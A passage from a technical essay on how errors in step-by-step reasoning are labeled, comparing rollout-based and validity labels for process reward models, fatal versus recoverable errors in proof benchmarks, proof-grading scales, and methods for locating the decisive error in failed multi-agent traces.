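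Consensus filtering avoids the dispute about recoverable errors by removing most of them. In the running example, the judge would mark step 2, but the rollouts would indicate no error because every prefix had at least one success, so both Solution A and Solution B would be removed. The remaining errors are mostly steps that the judge marks as wrong and that the solver failed to recover from in eight attempts, so the two definitions rarely conflict in the training data.

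Zhang and colleagues tested whether a PRM trained this way overlooks errors that don't prevent a correct final answer. They used the ProcessBench solutions that contain an error but end in the right answer. The next table compares how often Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which they trained on consensus-filtered data, located the error in those solutions and in all faulty solutions. It leaves out the grade-school set, which had only seven faulty solutions with right answers.

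| Problem set | Faulty solutions with right answers | Error located in these | Error located in all faulty solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94 | 68.1% | 68.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 161 | 48.4% | 55.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 259 | 56.0% | 55.2% |

The PRM did worse on survivable errors in only one of the three sets. It seems to have learned what a wrong step looks like from errors that were mostly fatal, and to recognize the same faults in solutions that recover. A PRM trained from the same starting model on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels found between 1.2% and 9.6% of the survivable errors.

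### Two labels for each step

In *DuaShepherd*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) kept both kinds of label. They trained one PRM on PRM800K and another on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, then used both to score the same solutions. They trained a third model to predict the two scores through separate outputs, one for correctness and one for potential, and multiplied these to get the final score.

On ProcessBench, the correctness output alone had an F1 of 59.0, the potential output 27.2 and their product 65.5. Surprisingly, the product did better than correctness alone, even though the potential output is a poor error detector. Part of the reason may be that multiplying by a number below 1 lowers every score. Wu and colleagues counted a step as wrong if its score fell below 0.5, so lowering the scores has the same effect as a stricter threshold. The correctness output alone might also have improved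 with a stricter threshold.

They also used the outputs to choose among 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for solutions from three models.

| Model writing the solutions | Correctness | Potential | Product | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.6 | 50.4 | 52.6 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 62.6 | 56.0 | 62.2 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 80.4 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 84.0 |

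The product of the two outputs beat each output alone for only one of the three. Wu and colleagues justify the product by the chain rule of probability, which requires the chance of success *given that the steps are correct*, but the potential output estimates the chance of success whether or not they are correct. The product also merges the cases that the two labels were meant to separate. A wrong step that the solver usually repairs might score 0.1 for correctness and 0.9 for potential, while a sound step on a nearly hopeless problem might score 0.9 and 0.1. Both products are 0.09, so the difference is lost unless the two scores are kept separate.

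### Choosing a label for search, training and audit

Gan and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision across several uses. They trained versions of their break-and-repair model on human step labels, on the final results of complete solutions, or on both. A model that learns from many final results also learns which prefixes tend to succeed, even though final results aren't rollout labels. All figures in the table are percentages except the ProcessBench F1.

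| Training labels | Best-of-N | Beam search | ProcessBench | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| Final results only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 | 61.6 |
| Both | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 65.4 |
| Both, with repair probability fixed at 0 | 73.6 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 63.2 |

The difference is clearest in search, where the model trained only on step labels trailed the one trained on final results by almost ten points. Two partial solutions can both be free of errors while only one is making progress toward an answer, and a validity label doesn't distinguish between them. The shortage of step labels probably contributed too, since the team used only a fifth of PRM800K. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with far more step labels and a larger (though older) base model, averaged only 64.8 in the same search.

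In reinforcement learning, Gan and colleagues used the step scores only on problems where every attempt had failed. The model started at 59.2, and standard training on final answers raised it to 63.0. Adding scores from either kind of label alone gave a result below 63.0, while combining both kinds gave 65.4. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave 63.3, so good validity labels at least do no harm here. The comparison doesn't include the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues, who didn't compare those rewards with validity labels either, so it is unclear which makes the better training reward. Fixing the repair probability at zero, which treats every error as permanent, lowered all four results. A training reward should therefore probably let a solution regain credit after a repair, however the original error is labeled.

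Someone auditing whether the written reasoning is sound needs the validity label. One of Xie and colleagues' examples asks for the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. On a scale from 0 to 100, the PRM with plain rollout labels gave this step 88.9, the relabeled one 42.6 and the refined one 35.8. An auditor needs to know the claim is false even if most solvers would go on to correct it.

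The table's ProcessBench column supports validity labels less than one might expect, because the model trained only on final results came within about two points of the one trained on step labels. However, Gan and colleagues took those final results from a dataset that an LLM judge had already filtered, which removes some solutions that reach a right answer by faulty reasoning. An auditor can also use the remaining chance of success to decide which errors to examine first. In the running example, steps 2 and 3 are both wrong, but the double count deserves attention first because it lowers V much more than the slip does.

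## Errors in a proof that a small correction would fix

Rollout labeling needs a known answer to check against, such as 98 in the running example. But a sound proof that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd n can end with the same sentence as a worthless one. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, note that many olympiad-level problems have no short answer, and that short answers are often much easier to guess than to derive.

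A reader can judge how much a mistake matters by asking how hard it would be to correct. An error is locally fixable if a small edit removes it and the rest of the argument still holds. Unlike a repaired error, it remains in the finished text, so the reader has to correct it.

Each error in the running example can be fixed within its own step. Changing 45 to 50 in step 2 corrects the addition slip, and adding "− 15" in step 3 removes the double count. Later totals change, but the plan of adding the two sums stays the same. An error can therefore make an answer wrong, as the double count does in Solution B, and still be easy to fix. In a proof, the correction leaves the conclusion unchanged, and a reader can make it mentally and accept the proof. Grading schemes differ on whether the reader should do this.

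### Reading on to the first fatal error

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, collected 888 proofs that language models had written for problems from undergraduate to doctoral qualifying exams, and had experts with PhD-level training label them. The team rejected the first-error rule because models often make minor errors before the one that invalidates the proof.

The experts sort errors into two kinds:

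- A *fatal error* invalidates the overall chain of reasoning or prevents the proof from establishing its conclusion. The instructions give as examples an invalid use of a theorem, an unjustified implication that the argument needs, a proof of only one direction of an equivalence, and a necessary condition treated as sufficient.
- A *recoverable error* is a local issue that a minor correction or extra justification would repair without changing the main strategy. Examples are notation slips, minor algebra mistakes and small omitted justifications.

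For each proof, annotators record the first fatal error step, the recoverable error steps before it, and a written comment explaining what works and what fails. If a proof has no errors of one kind, they enter −1 for that kind. An annotator who can't decide between fatal, recoverable and no error flags the case for discussion.

The annotators also see several language models' assessments of the proof, including guesses at the first wrong step. They are told not to trust these by default, but the assessments may still draw their attention to errors that models detect and away from those that models miss.

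One of the paper's examples is an attempted proof that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve enclosing a given area. Step 5 defines a vector pointing to the right of the curve but uses a curvature formula that assumes it points left, so the curvature has the wrong sign. The proof needs only that the curvature is constant, which is true with either sign. Step 9 concludes that the circle is the shortest because a shortest curve would have to be a circle, but this doesn't show that a shortest curve exists. The experts marked step 5 as recoverable and step 9 as fatal.

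Under the first-error rule, a labeler would have recorded only the sign error at step 5, even though the proof fails for an unrelated reason.

The scheme still lets annotators stop partway through a proof, though later, at the first fatal error. A proof with one fatal gap can therefore have the same record as a proof with three, so the step labels don't show how much work it would take to save a failed proof.

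### Errors that fit both definitions

An error is classed as fatal based on what the proof fails to establish as written, but as recoverable based on how little it would take to correct. Four invented examples show where this difference causes problems.

Suppose a model is proving that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for odd n. It writes n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n − 1), sets n = 2k + 1, and continues with 2k(2k + 2) = 4k(k + 1), which is divisible by 8 because k(k + 1) is even. The second factor should have been n + 1, but this is clearly a recoverable sign typo because the model uses the correct value, 2k + 2, in the next step.

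Suppose a model has to prove that n is even if and only if n² is even. It shows that n must be even when n² is, but omits the other direction, which takes one line, since (2k)² = 2(2k²). This error fits the definition of recoverable, because a minor addition repairs it without changing the strategy. But the list of fatal errors includes proving only one direction of an equivalence.

In another proof, about a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, a model cites the lemma that every continuous function is bounded. The lemma is false, since f(x) = x is unbounded on the whole number line. However, a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval is bounded, and if the proof needs only that, replacing the citation fixes it, although an invalid use of a theorem is also on the fatal list. This correction takes more work than fixing the sign typo, because the reader has to know the weaker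 lemma and check that it suffices wherever the model used the false one.

A model has to prove that no positive whole numbers satisfy x⁶ + y⁶ = z⁶. It rewrites the equation as (x²)³ + (y²)³ = (z²)³ and writes that two positive cubes obviously can't add up to a cube. This is true, but it is Fermat's Last Theorem for exponent 3, which contains all the difficulty of the problem. The size of the correction depends on what the model may assume. A few words are enough if it may cite famous theorems, but otherwise it has to prove the exponent 3 case. Kong and colleagues' instructions for writing proofs allow any named result famous enough to have a Wikipedia page, so a citation might well be enough under their rules.

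The missing direction and the false lemma satisfy both definitions, and the instructions don't settle which has priority. Discussion helps only if an annotator is unsure, but two annotators could each be certain and still choose different labels.

A more direct test is to make the correction and see what else has to change. Kong and colleagues came close. To get more valid proofs for training, they gave models the experts' suggested corrections, had them revise their faulty proofs, and kept about 1,200 revisions that other strong models accepted. But the paper doesn't report comparing each revision with the original to see whether the other steps remained.

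### One verdict for small and large errors

According to the annotation guide, a recoverable error alone does not necessarily invalidate a proof. But the benchmark counts a proof as correct only if it has no fatal or recoverable errors. The table shows the verdicts for the real proof about the shortest curve and three invented variants.

| Errors in the proof | First fatal step | Recoverable steps | Verdict |
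|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | correct |
| Sign convention, step 5 (invented) | −1 | 5 | incorrect |
| Sign convention, step 5; no shortest curve shown to exist, step 9 (real) | 9 | 5 | incorrect |
| False premise, step 1 (invented) | 1 | −1 | incorrect |

A proof that is correct apart from one wrong sign gets the same verdict as a proof that fails at the start. The experts carefully distinguished recoverable errors from fatal ones, but either kind makes a proof incorrect. The verdict depends on the line between a recoverable error and no error, which is also hard to draw. For example, a "small omitted justification" is a recoverable error and makes the proof incorrect, whereas omitting a "conventional" intermediate step is acceptable.

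This affects how to read the benchmark's figures for "invalid" proofs. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting wrongly accepted 112 of them. Kong and colleagues attribute 11 of these to citation errors, where the mathematical statement is right but the proof cites the wrong earlier step or lemma. Another 15 involved local calculation mistakes, which may or may not have been serious. The largest group, 51 cases, involved unjustified leaps, which could be small omissions or fatal gaps.

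The paper doesn't report how many of the 888 proofs had only recoverable errors, so readers would need the annotations to calculate how the scores would change if those proofs counted as valid.

The strict verdict probably matters less for the other half of the benchmark, where models write proofs for 245 problems and an automatic verifier trained on expert labels grades the proofs. GPT-5.5 failed on 94 problems. In 27 of those, it got wrong whether the statement was true or which direction it had to prove. Only two failures were calculation or citation errors, so forgiving small slips would not have raised its score much.

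### How well models judged the proofs

Kong and colleagues asked 11 models to assess the 888 proofs and list any errors. An LLM judge then compared each list with the expert's record. For a proof that the experts had marked incorrect, the model earned:

- 1 point for finding the first fatal error and all the recoverable errors before it, for the right reasons and without significant false alarms;
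- 0.75 for finding the fatal error but missing some recoverable ones or raising a few minor false alarms;
- 0.5 for rejecting the proof without finding the fatal error;
- 0 for accepting the proof.

For the shortest-curve proof, a model that flags no correct steps would earn 1 point for flagging both steps 5 and 9, 0.75 for flagging only step 9, and 0.5 for flagging only step 5. Separate rules cover proofs with only recoverable errors.

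The next table gives results for seven of the models. Balanced F1 combines the scores on valid and invalid proofs in the same way as F1 in ProcessBench, and here it takes the model's reasons into account. All figures are averages over four attempts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score on invalid proofs, with reasons | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
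| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 47.9 |

The paper describes the scores on invalid proofs as accuracies, but under the points system they appear to be average credit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 70.6% of the invalid proofs and earned an average of about 0.79 points per rejection, which gives its score of 55.8. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is too small to be meaningful.

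None of these scores measures whether a model can tell a fatal error from a recoverable one. The models only had to list errors, and the scoring rules state that a model need not call any error fatal. A model that treated the sign error at step 5 as seriously as the gap at step 9 could still earn full credit.

Models that were better at writing proofs tended to grade proofs more strictly. Kong and colleagues tested 11 models on both skills, using 31 doctoral-level problems and 91 proofs to grade. Proof-writing ability had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the score on invalid proofs and −0.49 with the score on valid proofs. GPT-5.5, the best prover, scored 53 on the valid proofs, compared with 96 for Claude Opus 4.8. These numbers are rough because there were so few proofs and models, but GPT-5.5 showed the same tendency on the full set, where it rejected 95 valid proofs. The team attributed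 94 of those rejections to excessive strictness, often over a routine omission or a harmless choice of notation.

Some of this strictness may come from the models' instructions, which were to accept a claim only if the proof adequately justified it, and to judge conservatively when a plausible step lacked support. The instructions didn't specify which omissions the experts regarded as conventional. A model that follows such instructions literally will reject some proofs that a mathematician would accept.

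The team also chose proofs that were hard to judge. They had one model check each candidate proof several times and kept those on which its verdicts varied. The scores therefore probably understate how well models judge ordinary proofs. All the models date from July 2026 or earlier.

### Partial credit for nearly correct proofs

Olympiad graders score proofs from 0 to 7 instead of marking them only right or wrong. For their 60 proof problems, Luong and colleagues reduced the scale to four main grades: 7 for a complete and rigorous proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly incorrect proof with some relevant results, and 0 for the rest. Their human experts could also give scores in between. On this scale, a proof loses one point for a small error and usually six or seven for a fatal one.

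Graders still need a rule for what earns a 6. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), an automated system that rewrites its own grading prompt arrived at a rule that allows a minor local gap or an arithmetic slip but never a missing major lemma. Under this rule, the proof with the sign typo would lose at most one point. The proof about sixth powers would probably not get a 6, because the cube claim is the major lemma, unless the grader counted it as a standard result that the model had merely failed to name.

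The effect of asking a grader to be conservative depends on the grading scale. The prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) gives a plausible but under-justified step "conservative partial credit". The prompt of Kong and colleagues has almost the same sentence, but tells the grader to note the gap and "judge conservatively". A cautious grader can deduct one or two of the seven points under the first prompt, but must choose between two verdicts under the second and will therefore reject.

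Points can also reflect how much of the proof depends on the faulty step. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, matching each error to a deduction in the marking scheme. They penalized gaps in fundamental steps more heavily because a solution with such a gap typically also loses points for later parts of the proof. In a problem about the digits of a number in base 2n, for instance, a solution that mishandles the base loses more than the points for that step. The larger deduction is sensible if the later work fails, but it penalizes a locally fixable error as though it were fatal if a short correction would restore that work.

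Automatic graders make little use of the grade for minor errors. *Hyperagents* (2026) tested Luong and colleagues' grader on human-graded proofs, about 162 of which had the grade "almost" (a figure inferred from the reported changes in recall). The grader labeled 98 of these correct, 27 incorrect, and only 13 "almost". Most of its mistakes were lenient, so it often overlooked or forgave the small error. But each of the 27 proofs labeled incorrect lost six points more than the one point its error warranted. A grader found by automated search recognized 43 of the "almost" proofs.

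Strict checking of small errors is sometimes better. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) has models search for proofs in theoretical computer science, and its verifier may not excuse a gap in any step the argument depends on as "minor" or "not fatal". The search breaks a theorem into smaller claims, and a direct proof may cite one of them only after the system has proved it. A gap excused in one claim could therefore spread to every proof that cites it. The rule also makes it harder for a language model to accept a step it hasn't checked. A reader deciding whether a finished proof is essentially right has less reason to be this strict.

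### Corrections that depend on missing information

An error may need only a tiny edit and still be impossible to correct from the text. *The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies such errors in operations research, where a system turns a person's description of a planning problem into a mathematical model and solves it. The errors are in the description, so if a planner misstates a budget, the system can solve the stated problem perfectly and still give bad advice.

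The team calls an error recoverable if the description could reasonably mean at least one specification and all such specifications imply the same correction. Suppose the budget is 100 but the planner writes "approximately 80". A reader can tell from "approximately" that the figure may be wrong, but not what the right one is, so the error is unrecoverable. If another sentence gives the exact total, the same edit becomes recoverable.

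Any valid correction can repair a proof. A reader can supply the missing direction of the even-number proof in several ways, regardless of which one the model intended. A budget, by contrast, has one right value, which a reader can't find through mathematical skill. The sign typo is recoverable in both senses, because the next expression shows which sign the model intended.

She and her colleagues tested systems on 414 descriptions. A language model had rewritten error-free originals to add mistakes and the vague wording of an uncertain user. Of the 1,128 errors, 533 were recoverable and 595 were not. Only 91 descriptions had no unrecoverable errors. The table shows the percentage of errors that each of three systems corrected, judged against the originals.

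| System | Recoverable errors corrected | Unrecoverable errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, step-by-step prompt | 46.1 | 42.1 |
| Claude Opus, with the team's method | 77.5 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned with the team's method | 94.0 | 80.4 |

The fine-tuned model corrected 80% of the errors labeled "unrecoverable", which is odd if the text doesn't determine their corrections. The model had trained on descriptions produced in the same way, so it may have learned what kinds of mistakes to expect. But Claude Opus corrected 62% without that training, which suggests that many of the original values were easy to guess. Some of the labels may also be too strict. As the team points out, a correction that matches the original doesn't show that the description supported it. A success rate therefore can't replace the definition of a recoverable error, because it would include lucky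 guesses.

When an error is unrecoverable, the system should ask the user for clarification. The team had GPT-5.5 judge whether each description alone contained enough information to make every correction. It recognized 286 of the 323 descriptions that lacked enough information, and it asked for clarification unnecessarily for 34 of the 91 that had enough. The 37 it missed are more worrying, because the system then solves a problem that may not be the user's, with no sign that anything is wrong.

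## The error that decided a failure

When a trace fails, a developer usually wants to know which single step, if done correctly, would have led to success. The earliest such step is the decisive error. The idea comes from research on agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

### Correcting one step and rerunning the rest

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, define the decisive error for systems in which several agents take turns. Let τ be a failed trace. To test step t, one would

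1. keep every step before t as it was,
2. replace the action at step t with the right one, and
3. let the same agents continue from there and see whether they complete the task.

Write R(τ, t) for the new trace. The steps that pass this test form the set

K(τ) = {t : τ fails and R(τ, t) succeeds}.

If K(τ) is not empty, the decisive step is its earliest member, t* = min K(τ), and the agent that acted at that step is responsible for the failure.

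Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar test a year earlier in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, but there the actions after the corrected step also change "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this brings back the first-error rule, because correcting the first mistake and doing everything afterwards correctly leads to success, however harmless that mistake was. Xia and colleagues avoid this because their agents can still make the later mistakes after the correction.

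Solution B, which ends at 113, shows the difference. The table lists the answer after each correction, assuming the solver otherwise repeats its method.

| Corrected step | Same solver continues | All later steps are also right |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Multiples of 5 sum to 50 | 63 + 50 = 113, wrong | 98 |
| 3. 63 + 45 − 15 = 93 | the recheck adds the missing 5, giving 98 | 98 |
| 4. Recheck gives 50, and 15 counts once | 98 | 98 |
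| Decisive step | 3 | 2 |

With the same solver, K = {3, 4}, so the double count at step 3 is decisive and the addition slip is not. Solution A contains the same double count but has no decisive error, because it ends in the right answer.

### Why agent researchers needed a different label

Agent traces are long, and most of their mistakes don't cause the failure. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked every error in 50 failed traces and found 381, or 7.6 per trace. The original datasets label only one error per trace as decisive. The other 331 errors had the following outcomes.

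| Outcome | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent later repaired it | 205 | 61.9% |
| It persisted to the end | 104 | 31.4% |
| Nobody repaired it, but no later step used it | 22 | 6.6% |

One agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision depended on the number. A developer who followed the first-error rule would spend much of their time on mistakes like this or on ones the agent had already fixed.

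In a system with several agents, the label also shows which component to change. A web-browsing agent that misreads a page needs a different fix from a coordinating agent that sends the browsing agent to the wrong site.

### Labels from experts

Zhang and colleagues built the first dataset for this task, Who&When. It contains 184 failed traces from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer real-world questions, many of which required searching the web. In 126 of the traces, an algorithm assembled a team of agents for the question, and these traces have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have up to 130 steps.

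Three experts labeled the traces, naming for each one the responsible agent, the step where its error occurred and the reason for the failure. They discussed uncertain cases until everyone agreed, then checked each other's work. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per trace, partly because the experts had to revisit websites to find out whether a page lacked the information or the agent had missed it.

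The experts labeled the failures without rerunning anything, so their labels are informed opinions about what a rerun would show. Their guideline told them to choose the agent that "should be directly responsible", to allow for some subjectivity, and to pick the agent with the most serious mistake if several had made mistakes. They had to name an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake, and they did not always agree at first.

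### Labels from models and from reruns

Zhang and colleagues also asked language models to find the decisive step. A model either read the whole trace at once, read it one step at a time and stopped at the first error, or repeatedly chose the half of the trace that contained the error. When GPT-4o read everything at once, it named the right agent in just over half of the traces but located the step less often than random guessing would have.

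In AgentLocate, Xia and colleagues treat a judge model's first answer as a hypothesis. Three evaluators with different instructions reexamine the trace, and each proposes an agent and a step, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The system selects the pair with the highest total confidence, and the team fine-tunes the judge on these verdicts and the reasons for them. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge that read whole traces found the correct step in 38.1% of the short traces in the test set and 16.7% of the long ones.

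The judge is supposed to imagine the correction and what would follow from it, but its prompt doesn't mention a correction or a rerun. Under the prompt, the judge has to name the agent directly responsible for the wrong solution and the step at which that agent first made a mistake. In Solution B, where one model wrote everything, a judge that followed this instruction would answer step 2, while the formal definition gives step 3.

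AgenTracer, an earlier system, replays traces with changes and checks whether the outcome changes. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that this is closer to a causal test, but object that its conclusions can be unstable, because changing one step also alters later prompts, tool results and coordination between agents. Qi and colleagues add that replay needs an environment that behaves the same way each time. These practical difficulties are real, but if the same correction sometimes leads to success and sometimes doesn't, then its effect really does vary, and a judge that predicts the outcome without a rerun hides that variation.

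In Xia and colleagues' tests, AgenTracer found the labeled step less often than AgentLocate did. With the Qwen model, for example, AgenTracer found it in 11.9% of the short traces. The reference labels were the experts' judgments, so the comparison shows which system agrees better with experts, not which is better at finding members of K.

### Following each error to the end of the trace

Qi and colleagues' TrajDebug system also relies on a language model's judgment, but it first determines what happened to each error. It does this in three stages, using detailed text for nearby steps and summaries for distant ones.

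In the first stage, the model looks for errors one step at a time. It may report an error only if it can quote, word for word, both the wrong statement or action and the passage it conflicts with. The conflicting passage can come from the task instructions, an earlier observation or the same step.

In the second stage, the model groups errors that conflict with the same thing, since an agent that overlooks a rule while planning will often break it while acting. It then decides whether a later step resolved the error and whether the error left a *terminal footprint*. There are three kinds of footprint:

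- an irreversible change, such as placing a wrong order;
- a wrong claim or choice that still shows in later steps or the final state;
- a repair that came so late that more than half of the trace had passed since the error.

These two judgments give four states, and only errors with a footprint become candidates for the decisive error.

| | No footprint | Footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | clean resolution, dropped | costly resolution, kept |
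| Not resolved | latent, dropped | manifest, kept |

A "costly resolution" is an error that the agent repaired but that may still have caused the failure by leaving too little time for the rest of the task. A record of whether later steps used and repaired an error would not show this unless it also included the step numbers.

In the third stage, the model reads the trace and the list of candidates and picks one step. It has to judge whether the agent could have succeeded without that error, but it doesn't test this by rerunning the trace. The prompt also has rules for choosing between plausible candidates:

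- Steps 1 to 3 are often normal exploration and should not count unless they clearly introduce the root cause.
- The model should prefer the first step where the agent had enough information to proceed correctly but made the error anyway.
- If a later step only repeats or amplifies a mistake, the model should choose the step where the mistake began.
- If the agent repeats a flawed strategy, the model should choose the step that introduced it. If the strategy was reasonable, it should choose the first step that carried it out wrongly.
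- Recoverability serves only as a tie-breaker. Among otherwise similar candidates, the model should prefer the earliest one that made recovery unlikely.

One of the paper's examples is a 49-step conversation with an airline's booking agent. The customer wants to change their flights and possibly upgrade to business class on a budget of $200. The airline requires all flights in a booking to have the same cabin class. At step 25, the agent offers to upgrade only the outbound flight. The system then charges for business class on both flights, the payment fails, and the agent tries one payment method after another before handing the customer to a human.

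TrajDebug found nine separate errors in this trace and kept four as candidates:

| First step | Error | Footprint |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | leaves a $30 insurance fee out of the calculations | late repair |
| 25 | offers to upgrade one flight only | still shows at the end |
| 33 | tries to split a payment, which the system doesn't allow | still shows at the end |
| 39 | keeps retrying a gift card that has failed | still shows at the end |

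Without the error at step 25, the agent would have had no reason to make the two payment errors, but it could still have offered the impossible upgrade without the error at step 13. TrajDebug therefore selected step 25, as the human annotators had. The first-error rule would have selected step 9, where the agent left the customer's preferred hours out of a flight search. That error did no harm because the next turn still produced a suitable flight.

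### How often TrajDebug finds the labeled step

Qi and colleagues tested TrajDebug on 869 failed traces in seven sets. Two sets were new, one of 400 customer-service traces and one of 86 programming traces that averaged 120 steps. A prediction counted as correct only if it named the exact step labeled. The next table gives the percentage of correct predictions on Who&When for systems without access to the right answer to the question. The GPT-4o results come from Zhang and colleagues, who used different prompts.

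| Method | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole trace at once | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole trace at once | 46.8 | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, whole trace at once | 46.8 | 27.6 |
| TrajDebug, with Qwen3-235B | 48.4 | 22.4 |

Models have improved a lot at this task since 2025, with or without a special method. Averaged over the seven sets, Qwen3-235B scored 34.1% with TrajDebug and 25.7% without it. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 31.3%. TrajDebug used about 40 times as many tokens as a single direct answer, but the extra computing doesn't explain most of the gain, because a majority vote among 40 direct answers from Qwen3-235B scored only 29.6%.

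The filter in the second stage is less reliable than the airline example suggests. The labeled step was among the candidates in only 42% of the traces. In the rest, the first stage had missed it or the second had dropped it. TrajDebug picked the labeled step 45.5% of the time when it was a candidate and 39.1% of the time when it wasn't, since the prompt allows the model to choose a step that is not on the list. Following the errors does help, because accuracy on the two new sets fell from 38.6% to 31.3% without the second stage. But much of the accuracy seems to come from the final reading of the whole trace.

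Qi and colleagues also used the diagnoses to help an agent that had failed. They generated advice based on the predicted step and had the agent restart the task with it. In one comparison, they used the same generator for all the advice and changed only the step it was about.

| Advice based on | Airline | Retail | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, first attempt | 78.0 | 84.2 | 72.0 |
| Step predicted by direct prompting | 86.0 | 90.4 | 78.0 |
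| Step predicted by TrajDebug | 88.0 | 93.0 | 80.0 |

The figures are percentages of tasks completed. Only failed tasks got a second attempt, so the rates could not fall. The comparison also doesn't include a second attempt without advice. The gap between the last two rows better measures the benefit of a more accurate label. It is about two percentage points, or two of the 100 programming tasks.

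### When no single correction is enough

K can be empty if a trace contains two independent errors and repairs neither. Suppose Solution B had stopped at step 3, with the answer 108. Correcting only the addition slip gives 63 + 50 = 113, and correcting only the double count gives 63 + 45 − 15 = 93. Neither is the correct answer, 98, so neither step is in K, although both steps are wrong and the trace failed. Xia and colleagues define the decisive step only when K is nonempty.

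In the 50 agent traces that Qi and colleagues examined, an average of two errors per trace persisted to the end in addition to the decisive one. Some of these probably followed from the decisive error, like the payment errors in the airline example, and would not have occurred if the agent had avoided it. The count therefore doesn't show how often K is empty. The expert labels in Who&When can't show it either, because the guideline required labelers to name one agent and one step for every trace. A labeler who suspects two independent causes could record the smallest set of steps that, if all corrected, would have led to success. In the shortened Solution B, that set is steps 2 and 3.

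Whether K is empty also depends on how much a corrected step may contain. An ideal solver at step 3 might notice that 45 was also wrong and write 98 at once, which would put step 3 in K. If a correction could be of any size, the corrected first step could state the answer, and every failed solution would have a decisive error at its first step. The definition needs a limit, such as correcting only the error made at that step.

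K can also have several members, as it does for the full Solution B. The earliest is where the failure began, and the latest is the last point at which one correction would have prevented it. At step 4 the solver was already rechecking its work, and subtracting 15 there would still have given 98, so someone designing a final check would want to know about that step too.

### When the rerun is a matter of chance

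The definition treats a rerun as something that either succeeds or fails, but a solver that samples its text at random may do one today and the other tomorrow. Let p_t be the probability of success after correcting step t. If a labeler reruns the trace once for each correction and takes the earliest success, the probability that step t gets the label is

p_t × (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_{t−1}).

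Suppose that after the slip in Solution B is corrected, the solver avoids the double count in 30% of reruns, so p_2 = 0.3. Suppose also that p_3 = 0.8 and p_4 = 1. Step 1 needs no correction, so it is left out. The label then falls on step 2 with probability 0.30, step 3 with probability 0.56, and step 4 with probability 0.14. It therefore misses step 3, which contains the double count, 44% of the time.

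Taking the earliest success makes this worse in long traces. If 50 harmless slips come before the decisive error, and a rerun from each has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A labeler can guard against this by running many continuations with and without the correction and requiring a clear difference in V.

### When the earliest correction replaces a reasonable choice

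An action can be in K even if it wasn't a mistake. In an example from Xia and colleagues, a user asks for an estimate of the earnings from collecting bottles, based on Wikipedia. One agent repeatedly fails to find the price per bottle there. Another agent then assumes a price, and the final answer is wrong. Xia and colleagues mark the assumed price as the decisive error. But a better search might have found the price and led to the right answer. If so, the failed search is also in K, and because it came first, it would be the decisive step under the formula.

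Zhang and colleagues avoid this by considering only steps that contain a mistake, which requires deciding separately what counts as a mistake. TrajDebug gives more precise instructions for that decision. An agent commits to an error only if it acts on a wrong belief, or states it without hedging, when evidence against that belief is already visible in the trace. If the evidence appears later, the error begins at the first step where the agent ignores it.

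This rule is sensible for assigning blame and for training, since a model shouldn't learn to avoid choices that were good given what it knew. A developer who mainly wants fewer failures might still prefer to know about the search, because a better search tool could prevent the problem whether or not anyone was at fault.

### Restarting agents just after an error

A decisive error is not necessarily hard to recover from. In the invented rollouts, the solver still reached 98 in three of eight attempts after the double count, and Solution A is one trace in which it did. The label means only that the agent didn't recover in the failed trace. Measuring recoverability requires returning to the point just after the error and letting the agent try again, as Hu and colleagues did with desktop agents.

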